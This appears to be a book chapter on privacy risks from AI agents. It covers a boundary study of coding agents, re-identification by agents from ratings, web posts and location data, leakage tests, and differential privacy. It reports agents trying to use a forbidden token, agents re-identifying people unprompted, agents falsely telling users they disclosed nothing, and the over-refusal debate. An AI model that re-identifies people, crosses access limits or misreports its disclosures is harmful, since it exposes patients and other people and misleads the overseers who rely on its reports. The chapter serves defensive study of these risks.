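*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how written rules affect what coding agents do at a boundary. Dhuri published his hypotheses and analysis code before the runs, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result later. The agents worked on small programs, with or without a one-page file of rules, and met temptations such as a forbidden service or an access token left where they could find it. A gate, ordinary software with no model in it, blocked forbidden requests. The agents tried to cross a boundary in five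 of 90 gated steps, three without the file and two with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. With 15 runs per condition at each boundary, these numbers are far too small to show whether the file made a difference.

One result hints that it did. Without the file, an agent running a DeepSeek model used the stray token in all five runs. With the file, the token never reached the service, though in one run the gate had to block an attempt. But rules can also make an agent perform worse. Two of Dhuri's rules happened to conflict on these tasks: one required a safeguard against repeated requests, and the other told agents to do exactly what the task asked. OpenAI's Codex followed the first, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A clinic that tells its agent both to complete every booking and to leave masked fields alone should specify which instruction takes priority.

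Software can enforce the rules on references and on most other routes to a value, because every call passes through it. It can't make an agent write an honest report or ask a modest question, so the instructions have to cover those. Software can partly enforce a rule against guessing. Millstone and colleagues' software missed the four reconstructed email addresses because it checked what the agents received and did, but not what they wrote in their final answers. The clinic's resolver holds the real values, so it could search everything the agent writes for them. But if it blocks only correct guesses, the agent can learn from each refusal that it guessed right. The software should therefore hold any message that contains a match for the receptionist to review, and give the agent the same reply it would get for any other delay.

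## Re-identification by agents

Re-identification means working out which person a record without names belongs to. This differs from guessing a hidden field, since an agent that infers diabetes from the type of appointment may still not know who the patient is. If it works out that the record is Maria Lopez's, everything else in the record is then linked to her, including details that nobody could have guessed.

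Removing names protects patients only as long as nobody can work out the names. Re-identifying patients used to take an expert and a lot of patience, but agents have made it much easier.

### Why a few details are enough

Suppose the clinic removes Maria Lopez's name, member number and email address and leaves the rest. The record now describes a woman born on 14 March 1961 who lives in postcode 60640 and has type 2 diabetes. In the earlier postcode area with 30,000 residents, birth date and sex allow about 60,000 combinations, twice as many as there are residents, so the chance that nobody else there shares hers is:

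(1 − 1/60,000)^29,999 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

Anyone with a list that shows names next to the same three details, as some American voter lists do, can then look her up. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts this way in the 1990s, after a state agency released employees' hospital records without names. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the governor lived. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode.

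In 2000 Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a remedy called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least *k* records. To reach *k* = 5, the clinic could shorten birth dates to years and postcodes to three digits, then delete any patient who still shares a combination with fewer than four others. Somebody who knows Maria Lopez's birth date and postcode could then narrow the search to no fewer than five records. But if all five patients have diabetes, that person learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

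The method also requires somebody to list the quasi-identifiers in advance, and almost any detail in a letter can be one. About 180 women in the postcode area share Maria Lopez's birth year. If one in ten of them has type 2 diabetes, 18 remain. She is probably the only one of those 18 who used to drive a school bus, so a referral letter that includes that detail would probably identify her.

### The Netflix ratings

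In 2006 Netflix published the ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that an attacker needs to know very little about a subscriber to find their record. Their program compared the few ratings an attacker knows with every record and gave more weight to obscure films, because fewer people rate them. It accepted the best match only if it scored clearly higher than the second best. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of subscribers. An attacker could get those ratings from a chat at work or from the person's reviews on another site.

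Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same job in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They told the agents in plain language what to compare and let them choose the method. They drew three random samples of 1,000 subscribers. For each target, the agent had to find the matching record from a few ratings. Each rating had an even chance of being one star off, and its date was shifted by up to three weeks.

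| Films known | Original method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

The paper's summary compares GPT-5's 79.2% with 56.0% for the original method, but the 56.0% comes from a version that tolerated date errors of only 14 days. The table uses the version that tolerated 21 days, which matches the noise. GPT-5 still did much better with two films, while Claude 4.5's results varied widely between draws. Finding one person among 1,000 is also far easier than among 480,000. Even so, the agents roughly matched a method that took two specialists to design.

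Ko and colleagues also tested an agent on search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006. They removed histories in which people seemed to have searched for their own names, then picked 40 that repeatedly referred to the same places, jobs or interests. Using the web, the agent named ten users whose identities the researchers could confirm. Because the researchers picked histories that looked promising, the result doesn't show how easy the average user is to identify.

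### InferLink

In those experiments, the agent was asked to find a match. Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink to see whether agents also link people when nobody asks them to.

Each of its 60 cases has two invented tables of ten people each. Only one table identifies the people, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns. Three hold ordinary details, such as the kinds of products a customer buys, and two hold rarer ones, such as an unusual number of refunds. Depending on the case, the shared details are personal habits, places and times, or a mixture. Each table also has four columns of its own that the task requires.

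The agent gets the same two tables with one of three requests. In one case, for example, the user asks:

- whether customers who write reviews spend more over the years (an ordinary analysis)
- whether any customers appear in both the purchase history and the anonymous reviews, to check that reviewers are real buyers
- which anonymous reviews come from customer CUST-2847, whom the user suspects of boosting a product's ratings.

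The researchers counted a person as linked if the agent identified the match at any point in the conversation, and scored from 0 to 1 whether it completed the task. They then repeated everything with a privacy instruction. It forbade the agent to match people across the tables, and told it to refuse requests to find a particular person and offer totals or averages instead. Each cell shows the result without the instruction and then with it:

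| Request | Result | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Person linked | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| | Usefulness | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both | Person linked | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| | Usefulness | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find a given customer | Person linked | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |
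| | Usefulness | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.45 |

With the ordinary request, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 46 of the 60 cases and GPT-5 in 8. The design may explain part of Claude's figure, because Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that need both tables, and the natural way to combine two tables about people is to match the rows. But GPT-5 did most of these tasks well without matching the person, so the tasks can't usually have required it.

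The tables are also so small that they allow only 100 possible pairs, and two rare details identify the right one. In a real customer database with thousands of similar people, agents would probably link fewer people correctly and more people wrongly.

For ordinary analysis, the instruction led Claude 4.5 to link far fewer people, with a loss of only 0.05 in usefulness. When the user named a customer, GPT-5 also lost 0.05, but Claude 4.5 lost more than half its score, which Ko and colleagues call over-refusal. That judgment is a little harsh, since the instruction told the models to refuse this kind of request. But GPT-5, like Claude 4.5, linked almost nobody, so it must have found more useful work to do while following the instruction.

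Without the instruction, the models almost never refused. The main exception was GPT-5, which refused a quarter of the requests to find a given customer from places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect it refused because these requests resembled attempts to track somebody.

### Finding people on the open web

InferLink's agents had both tables. An outsider who has only the nameless record must find the identifying data, usually on the web.

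Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew who the users were because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised what each user had written and removed names, links and account names, and an agent then searched the web for a person who matched the summary. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right, and it gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. To prevent misuse, the researchers published only an outline of the method.

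Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Lermen and colleagues think nine of these names are right, but they had to judge by hand because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants.

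The Hacker News result overstates the danger to most people, as the researchers admit. Someone who links a forum account to a CV isn't hiding, and probably writes more freely about work than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues expect agents to find fewer people elsewhere but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. Even if they are right, the names become less trustworthy. Their paper gives the formula:

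precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*W*)

Here *π* is the share of people who can be found. *T* is the share of findable people whom the agent names correctly, *F* is the share of findable people whom it misnames, and *W* is the share of unfindable people whom it names anyway. On Hacker News, everybody was findable, *T* was 67% and *F* was 7%. Suppose *W* is also 7% and only one person in 20 is findable. Precision then drops from 90% to 32%, so about two out of three names are wrong.

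An attacker can avoid this by accepting only the most certain matches. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones. They estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method could identify about 9% of the users who had one, and 90% of the matches it accepted would be correct.

Agents can also identify people from location data. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) simulated three weeks of phone locations around the home and work addresses supplied by 43 Swiss volunteers. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, in an average of 17 minutes and for $2.24 each. The volunteers were not selected for being easy to find online, so this sample is less biased than the Hacker News one, but it is small and Swiss public directories helped the agents. In 2007,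 a researcher tried something similar with real drivers' location data, without language models, and could name about 5% of the drivers.

### Newer models and the defences against them

InferLink used models from 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (October 2026). They generated 822 interviews about work, each based on a real person who had given their identity on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The strongest models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the open model Kimi K3, named 47–48% of these people when asked to. Anyone can run an open model privately, so a provider's safeguards can't stop everyone who wants to identify people this way.

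Three open models without web access still named 15–28% of the people, using what they had learned about them in training. This is a concern for a hospital with famous patients, but less so for Maria Lopez, who is unlikely to appear much in any model's training data.

People in real interviews are harder to identify. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews with scientists, artists and other workers, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches from the same collection. Some correct matches must have gone unverified, but the gap between 3% and 48% suggests that the danger depends heavily on what a person has put online.

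Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of their invented interviews, all of which at least one model had solved:

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names and similar details | 62.0% |
| Software masks them and a model rewrites the text | 45.9% |
| Plausible false values replace identifying details | 34.2% |
| The model is told not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

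Masking did little to prevent re-identification because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as mentions of a job, a project and the years somebody spent on it. False values, which resemble the surrogates a clinic might use, worked better. But they have to cover every mention of a detail, and some models detected contradictions between the false details and the true ones and treated the false ones as transcription errors.

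The instruction had the largest average effect, but the effect varied between set-ups. Two set-ups stopped naming people altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick named the right person slightly more often than before. The instruction also changed the answers more than the searches. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it, and some agents had typed it into a search query. If a clinic's agent did this, the provider would have the patient's name next to her record, even if the answer left it out. The clinic can prevent this by not giving web search to an agent that reads records without names.

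It is harder to stop the provider from linking one nameless conversation to another. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) shows an attack that linked two conversations by the same person, held five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates. Using new stand-ins for every session makes linking more difficult, but a patient's unusual circumstances stay the same across sessions.

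### Should an agent ever identify anyone?

The simplest rule is that an agent should never attempt re-identification. This rule is right when a stranger pastes in an anonymous post and asks who wrote it, but it works less well when an organisation has a good reason to identify someone.

Suppose a manufacturer announces that one batch of hip implants is breaking, and a hospital's research database lists which patients got them, without names. If an agent refuses to help identify those patients, they are left with faulty implants. Usually the hospital has kept a key that links the research numbers to names, and an authorised member of staff can look the patients up. If the key is lost, the agent could compare operation dates and ages with the hospital's own files. A wrong match would frighten one patient and might leave the right one without a warning, so somebody should check the implant's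 serial number before calling. But it is hard to see whom a refusal would protect, since the hospital already knows all these patients and has a duty to them.

Fraud checks are harder because an investigator and a shop owner who wants to punish a critic would both ask which reviews customer CUST-2847 wrote, and the agent can't tell them apart. The company that runs the review site usually knows which account posted each review, so its fraud team can look that up and leave a record of the search. Matching reviews to customers by their shopping habits is worse, because it bypasses that record and can lead the team to accuse the wrong customer. A bank that suspects one person of opening ten accounts under false names has no record of who is behind them to look up, so it has to infer this. An agent can reasonably help there if the bank has approved the work and a person reviews each match before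 anyone freezes an account.

Privacy audits, by definition, need re-identification. A hospital that wants to know whether its nameless records are safe to share has to let someone try to re-identify the patients, as the researchers in this chapter did. If well-behaved models all refuse, the hospital can't use them to test its data, while attackers use models that don't refuse. But an attacker would also claim to be running an authorised audit, so approval should come from the organisation's own settings, which the user can't change. The audit should use volunteers or invented patients where possible.

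The rule fails in a different way when the agent links records as a by-product of another task, because it never set out to identify anybody. Suppose the clinic's manager gives the agent an anonymous patient survey and last month's appointment list, and asks whether long waits make patients less satisfied. One angry patient mentions a 50-minute wait for an eye screening on a Tuesday morning. The list shows only one eye screening that morning, Maria Lopez's. The agent can answer the question with daily averages, so it doesn't need to make the match. If it notices the match anyway, it should keep her name out of its answer and its notes, and warn in general terms that the two files together can identify patients. Better still, the clinic could have a program calculate the averages and never show the agent both files.

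A better rule is that an agent should identify someone from nameless data only if the organisation responsible for the data has approved it for a stated purpose. Where a key exists, the agent should use it rather than infer who the person is. This rule won't stop an organisation that approves bad purposes. For example, a company could authorise its agent to find out who wrote a critical comment in an anonymous staff survey. A developer who wants the agent to refuse would have to forbid this regardless of the company's settings.

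### What the law says

The GDPR, the European data protection law, does not cover anonymised data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person. Data are only pseudonymised if somebody holds separate information that can restore the identities, such as the clinic's table of stand-ins, and the law still applies at least to whoever holds that information. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the technology available. Thees and colleagues argue that agents strengthen the case that re-identification is reasonably likely, since it now takes minutes and a few dollars. Their argument is convincing for detailed location data, but less so for a booking record with a birth year and an invented name.

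Whether pseudonymised data are also personal data for a recipient without the key was long in dispute. The EU's highest court addressed this on 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, explains, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form without having told the authors that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected. The court made three findings:

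- A person's opinion is information about that person, without any further test of its content or purpose.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because pseudonymisation may really prevent a recipient from identifying people.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collector can identify when it collects them, whatever the recipient can do later.

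The case concerned the data protection rules for the EU's own institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, from the law firm Baker Botts, points out that these rules define personal data in the same words as the GDPR. If Maria Lopez's clinic were in Dublin and sent its provider only records with random stand-ins, those records might not be personal data for the provider. They would still be personal data for the clinic, which would have to tell its patients about the provider either way.

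In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data that could identify somebody would not necessarily count as personal. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would narrow the concept considerably. The member states agreed, and their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The existing definition applies until the negotiations that follow are finished.

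Britain goes further and makes it a crime, under section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018, to re-identify de-identified personal data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. The penalty is a fine. The Act's defences cover most of the hard cases above. A person may show that the re-identification was necessary to prevent or detect crime, was required or authorised by law or a court order, or was justified in the public interest. Other defences cover journalism, research, and people who reasonably believed they had consent. Someone who tests whether de-identification works has a defence if they believed the test was in the public interest, meant no harm, and reported the result to the regulator or the responsible organisation without undue delay, where feasible within 72 hours. A hospital that traces its own implant patients needs no defence,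 because it can consent to the re-identification.

The Act punishes people and organisations, so an agent can't commit the offence. If an agent re-identifies someone as a by-product of its task, its user hasn't knowingly re-identified them, but "recklessly" could cover a user who knew the agent tended to do this and gave it both tables anyway. Users will find it harder to plead ignorance as results like InferLink's become more widely known.

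Researchers usually face a stricter rule, because they sign a contract. American health-privacy law lets a hospital share records that keep dates and postcodes but omit names and account numbers, if the recipient promises not to identify or contact the patients. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC-III hospital records, requires a similar promise. It also asks researchers to report the location of anything they find that might identify a patient, which would be a good instruction for an agent too. These promises still bind a researcher who works through an agent. If the agent matches a patient to a news story while looking for trends in blood pressure, the researcher may have breached the agreement without noticing, so it is safest to give the agent no web access and no tables containing names.

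## Testing for leakage through inference

Suppose the clinic has hidden Maria Lopez's diagnosis from its agent and wants to know whether anybody can still learn it. The usual test is to search everything the agent sent for "diabetes" and its variants. A match proves that the diagnosis leaked. If the search finds nothing, an observer may still be able to infer the diagnosis from other details, such as a request for a long slot in the eye clinic.

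### What a text search misses

*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) shows that a search for exact text can fail to detect a leak. One part of an AI system had private notes, which a second part could see in only one of two versions of the system. The researchers planted random strings in the notes and searched for them in what the second part wrote. They found none in either version, so the search couldn't show which version had exposed the notes. They then altered the notes and measured whether this changed how likely the second part was to write the same text. This test gave a score of 54.4% for the version with visible notes and 13.6% for the other.

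A language model that reads the transcripts can catch paraphrases, but it also misses many leaks. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that shops for a user and chats with the store's assistant. One user had mentioned a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition". A judge model that looked for disclosed facts did not flag messages like this. The researchers then showed another model what the store had seen, along with two possible private backgrounds. In the conversations that the judge had found clean, this model picked the right background about 62–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

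A test therefore has to cover everything an observer receives. At the clinic, the diagnosis could get out in at least six ways:

| Channel | Example | Who could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | "Please bring your glucose readings" | Anyone who reads the message |
| Tool queries | A web search about driving after diabetic eye drops | The search company |
| Choice of action | A booking in the eye clinic | The scheduling add-on |
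| Length and timing | A longer delay when there is more medical history to read | Anyone who can watch the traffic |
| Memory | A saved note that she comes for screening every March | Later users of the agent |
| Harmless outputs combined | A slot length, a reminder and a billing code | Anyone who receives all three |

Some of the signals that a website can pick up from an agent's visits reveal more than others. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. The site had to work out which of four topics the agent needed, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When a signal arrived, the site could identify the right topic 93.8% of the time from the agent's choice of link, 73.5% from the number of requests and 58.6% from their timing. The researchers designed the pages to provoke these signals, so an ordinary website would learn less.

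### Changing one fact and comparing the runs

A better test starts from the definition of noninterference that the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published in 1982. A system has noninterference if changing only the hidden value changes nothing that an observer can see. If the scheduling add-on receives exactly the same information whether a patient has diabetes or asthma, its owner can't use that information to infer which one the patient has, no matter how skilled the owner is.

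Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same record can differ. For agents, the definition therefore compares probabilities and usually allows a small difference. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, uses this version as a standard but doesn't claim to meet it, since no finite number of runs can prove that an agent always will. Showing that an agent fails to meet it is easier and can take only two secrets and one email. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent reads an account number and then an email with a planted instruction. The agent requests one web address when it has read one account number and a different address when it has read another.

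He and colleagues turn the definition into a guessing game like the one in the Prϵϵmpt paper, but with two records instead of two prompts. The attacker gets whatever the observer would see when the agent works on one of them, plus both versions of the hidden fact, and guesses which record it was. The score again runs from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for certainty:

advantage = |2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1|

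The clinic could play the game like this:

1. Write an invented record for a patient with type 2 diabetes, and a twin of that record for a patient with asthma. Hide the diagnosis in both.
2. Run the agent 100 times on each, with an empty memory every time, and save what the scheduling add-on receives.
3. Train an attacker on some of the runs, or give them to a language model as examples.
4. Let the attacker guess the diagnosis behind runs it has not seen.

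How the twins should differ depends on the kind of leak the clinic is looking for. If they differ only in the diagnosis field, any difference between the runs must come from the software around the agent, such as an error message or a tool's reply that depends on the raw value. But comparing these runs can't show what an observer could deduce from the rest of the record. Maria Lopez's history includes an earlier appointment, "diabetic eye screening, 12 March", which the agent can read. If the twin with asthma has the same entry, the runs will look alike and the clinic will find no leak, even though the entry reveals Maria's diabetes.

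To test for inference, the clinic has to give the twin the history a patient with asthma would have, perhaps including a breathing test on 12 March. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) uses a similar rule, so that when a secret changes, its necessary consequences change too.

Suppose the agent reads about the earlier eye screening and asks the add-on for a 40-minute slot in 90 of its 100 runs. For the twin with asthma, it does so in 20 of 100. An attacker who guesses "diabetes" when the slot is 40 minutes long and "asthma" otherwise is right in 90 + 80 of the 200 runs, or 85%, which is an advantage of 0.7. The add-on has received neither the diagnosis nor the earlier appointment. The clinic could fix this by also hiding past appointment types, or by having a program set the slot length.

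The job must not depend on the secret. If the new visit is an eye screening that takes 40 minutes, the add-on has to learn the length, and no agent could do the job without revealing it. TUPLE-Bench uses software to check that every permitted action costs the same for both twins. *AgentSecBench* (2026) allows necessary disclosures by defining noninterference "with permitted leakage", so the clinic would first list what each observer may learn.

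### How much has leaked

Security researchers often measure leakage in bits, by comparing an attacker who sees the agent's output with one who doesn't:

leakage = log2(success with the output / success without it)

Say the test records cover eight equally common diagnoses. An attacker who sees nothing guesses right 1 time in 8, or 12.5%. If an attacker who sees what the add-on receives guesses right 40% of the time, the leakage is log2(0.40/0.125), or about 1.7 bits. If the attacker could identify every diagnosis, the leakage would be 3 bits.

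This figure is an average, so it doesn't show how the risk varies between patients. The attacker might have a 40% chance of guessing each patient's diagnosis, or might know the diagnosis of 31% of patients for certain and guess for the rest. The clinic should therefore also check the patients whose diagnoses the attacker can infer most easily. It should also report the two success rates, because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3.2 in 1,000 is also 1.7 bits.

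The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that an attacker can guess some attributes from the make-up of the population, without access to the system. If 35% of the clinic's patients had diabetes, somebody who always guessed diabetes would be right 35% of the time, and a success rate of 40% would mean a leak of only 0.2 bits. So the clinic needs a second attacker, as capable as the first, who gets only public facts, such as the patient's age, sex and postcode. The agent's leak is measured by how much better the first attacker does than the second.

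A test with a weak attacker will make even a leaky agent look safe. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes attackers who practise on the same public model the victim uses to learn how a hidden yes-or-no fact affects the model's harmless answers. The clinic should let its own attacker practise in the same way. The advantage it measures will still be only a lower limit, because someone else may build a better attacker.

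The test also needs enough runs for a clean result to be reassuring. If the agent leaks in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. No leaks in 200 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or 15 leaks a week at a clinic that makes 1,000 bookings a week. The clinic would need about 3,000 runs without a leak to bring that limit down to 0.1%. Those runs would have to cover many patients, because 200 runs on Maria Lopez's record provide little evidence about anyone else's.

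That rule works for leaks that a tester can recognise in a single run, such as a birth date in a message. But in the guessing game, 200 guesses leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so an attacker who scores 50% might have a true accuracy of 57%. Cutting the margin to two points takes about 2,500 guesses.

### What agents reveal by what they do

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' choices on one website reveal what they have read on another. In one of the 100 tasks, the agent looked up the user's role in a trade union, then registered the user for a community event. It could register the user through the union or without naming any organisation, and both options worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

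The researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that had read a secret picked the option that matched it in 61.1% of sessions and the general option in 31.2%. Baseline agents, which went straight to the second website without a secret, picked the general option 87.2% of the time. Reading the secret therefore caused most of the choices that revealed it.

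The agents' own reports were not a reliable way to find leaks. In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent noted in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, but it revealed the secret in more than half of those sessions. In about a third of the sessions that leaked, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

Agents revealed some secrets much more often than others. They almost never revealed which health provider held the user's records, because they usually typed in the details by hand instead of importing them. But they often revealed the user's occupation or subscription. The test websites were simple and invented. On a real website, the general option that keeps the secret may be slower or more expensive, which would give an agent more reason to choose the revealing one.

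All these agents had read the secret. Leakage was less than half as high when the first task didn't require them to use it, mainly because they recorded it in memory less often. This supports hiding values the agent doesn't need, since an agent that never reads a diagnosis can act only on what it infers about it.

An agent's web searches can also reveal what it has read. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,001 research questions, most of which require both private company documents and the web. The attacker sees only the agent's web searches, in order. In one example, the agent searches twice for a grocer's growth in online traffic in 2020, finds the answer in a company document, and then searches for something else involving the figure 15%. The attacker can deduce that the grocer's online traffic grew by 15%.

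The researchers measured whether the attacker could work out the research question, answer specific questions about the documents, or make true claims about them unprompted. A small model leaked answers or claims, at least in part, in 34.0% of tasks. Training that penalised revealing searches cut this to 6.5%, and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for accuracy alone increased leakage.

He and colleagues tried the same training method on a version of their shopping agent that had to talk to the store's assistant to find the right product. The agent completed 91.2% of its tasks, but the attacker still had an advantage of 0.86. The penalty covered only searches, and the agent was leaking in its chats with the assistant. The researchers then trained an agent with a penalty for anything the store saw that helped to tell the twins apart. This reduced the attacker's advantage to 0.03,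 and the agent completed 83.8% of its tasks. They trained each version only once, on a small model, so the 7.4-point drop in task completion is a rough figure. But the comparison shows that an agent that passes a test of one channel may be leaking through another, so a clinic should test everything an observer sees.

### When several agents share a job

Agents that divide up a job can also leak data to one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five older models on 1,000 invented jobs in health care, finance, law and business. When several agents worked together, private data that the job didn't require appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7% and in messages between agents in 68.8%.

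An audit of final answers alone would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked data. Data leaked through at least one of the three channels in 68.9% of all runs, and in 41.7% of all runs the audit would miss the leak. The paper incorrectly reports the 41.7% as the share of violations missed.

The more agents there are, the more places a value can reach. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. Disclosure to agents outside the original pair reached 52.2%, compared with 0% in the smallest arrangement, which had no other agents. Adding a filter that checks who is about to receive each value cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%. The filter kept 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, whereas redacting everything kept only 20.5%. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the filter failed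 to detect the value.

Both studies looked for private values that agents passed on, verbatim or paraphrased. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether an attacker could infer a secret by combining harmless answers. In each of 119 scenarios, several agents held tables that revealed little by themselves. One table might match customer numbers to names, another to purchases and a third to insurance claims. By questioning all three agents, an attacker could learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he was probably worried about his heart.

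The table shows how often the agents stopped the attacker completely and how often they answered similar but harmless requests. The ranges cover Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5:

| How the agents decided | Attacker stopped | Harmless request answered |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasoned about its own table | 31–71% | 64–69% |
| Each also considered what the questioner might be after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
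| They pooled the questions they had received, and any one could veto | 87–90% | 66–70% |

Pooling the questions helped because no single agent could see the pattern, but the best set-up still handled both the sensitive request and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 62% of cases. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan, which few real attackers would have. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

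### Totals that reveal one person

Statistics that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined, a problem researchers have studied for decades. Suppose the clinic never shows its agent a diagnosis and lets it ask only for totals. The agent asks how many of Tuesday's 22 patients have diabetes and gets 9. It then asks the same about everyone except the 10:00 patient and gets 8. Maria Lopez is the 10:00 patient, so she has diabetes. A rule against reporting small groups wouldn't stop this technique, called differencing, because both groups are large.

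The clinic could make each total slightly wrong. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how little this helps if an attacker can ask enough questions. Suppose the attacker can ask for the number of diabetics in any group of the 22 patients, and every answer is off by at most *E*:

1. The attacker looks for a list of 22 yes-or-no diagnoses that fits every answer to within *E*. At least one exists, because the true list fits.
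2. Take the patients who have diabetes but whom the attacker's list marks "no". The true total for this group is its size, and the total according to the list is zero.
3. The clinic's answer for the group is within *E* of both totals, so the group has at most 2*E* members.
4. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2*E* patients "yes". It is therefore wrong about at most 4*E* patients.

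If *E* is 1, the attacker gets at least 18 of the 22 patients right. Asking about every possible group would take about four million questions. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that asking about random groups is enough to reconstruct almost the whole list if the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients. The number of questions then grows only slightly faster than the number of patients. In a database of 10,000 patients, errors of 10 or 20 would give little protection against an attacker who can ask that many questions.

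The US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own published 2010 census tables, and the records it produced exactly matched 46% of the population. Critics replied that guessing would have produced many of the same matches, so the dispute was partly about which baseline to compare the result against.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor argued that no method can give useful statistics and also rule out every disclosure. Suppose a neighbour knows that Maria Lopez's blood sugar is two points above the average for the clinic's patients. When the clinic publishes the average, the neighbour learns her blood sugar. He would learn it even if the clinic had left her record out of the calculation. The clinic can still promise that including a patient's record reveals almost nothing more about her than the statistics would reveal without it.

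### Differential privacy over a whole session

Differential privacy makes that promise exact. It works like the noise added to a single age, but it compares whole databases. For any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs:

probability that *D* gives an output in *S* ≤ e^ε × probability that *D′* does

When the agent asks a question such as "How many patients have diabetes?", the software adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε to the count. If ε is 1, the answer is typically off by about one patient. The values of ε for successive answers add up, so the software can set a limit on the total for a session and stop answering when the agent reaches it. If the limit is 1, an attacker who starts with a 1 in 8 chance of naming Maria Lopez's diagnosis can't raise that chance above 28%, a leak of at most 1.2 bits, however he combines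 the answers and even if he knows every other patient's diagnosis.

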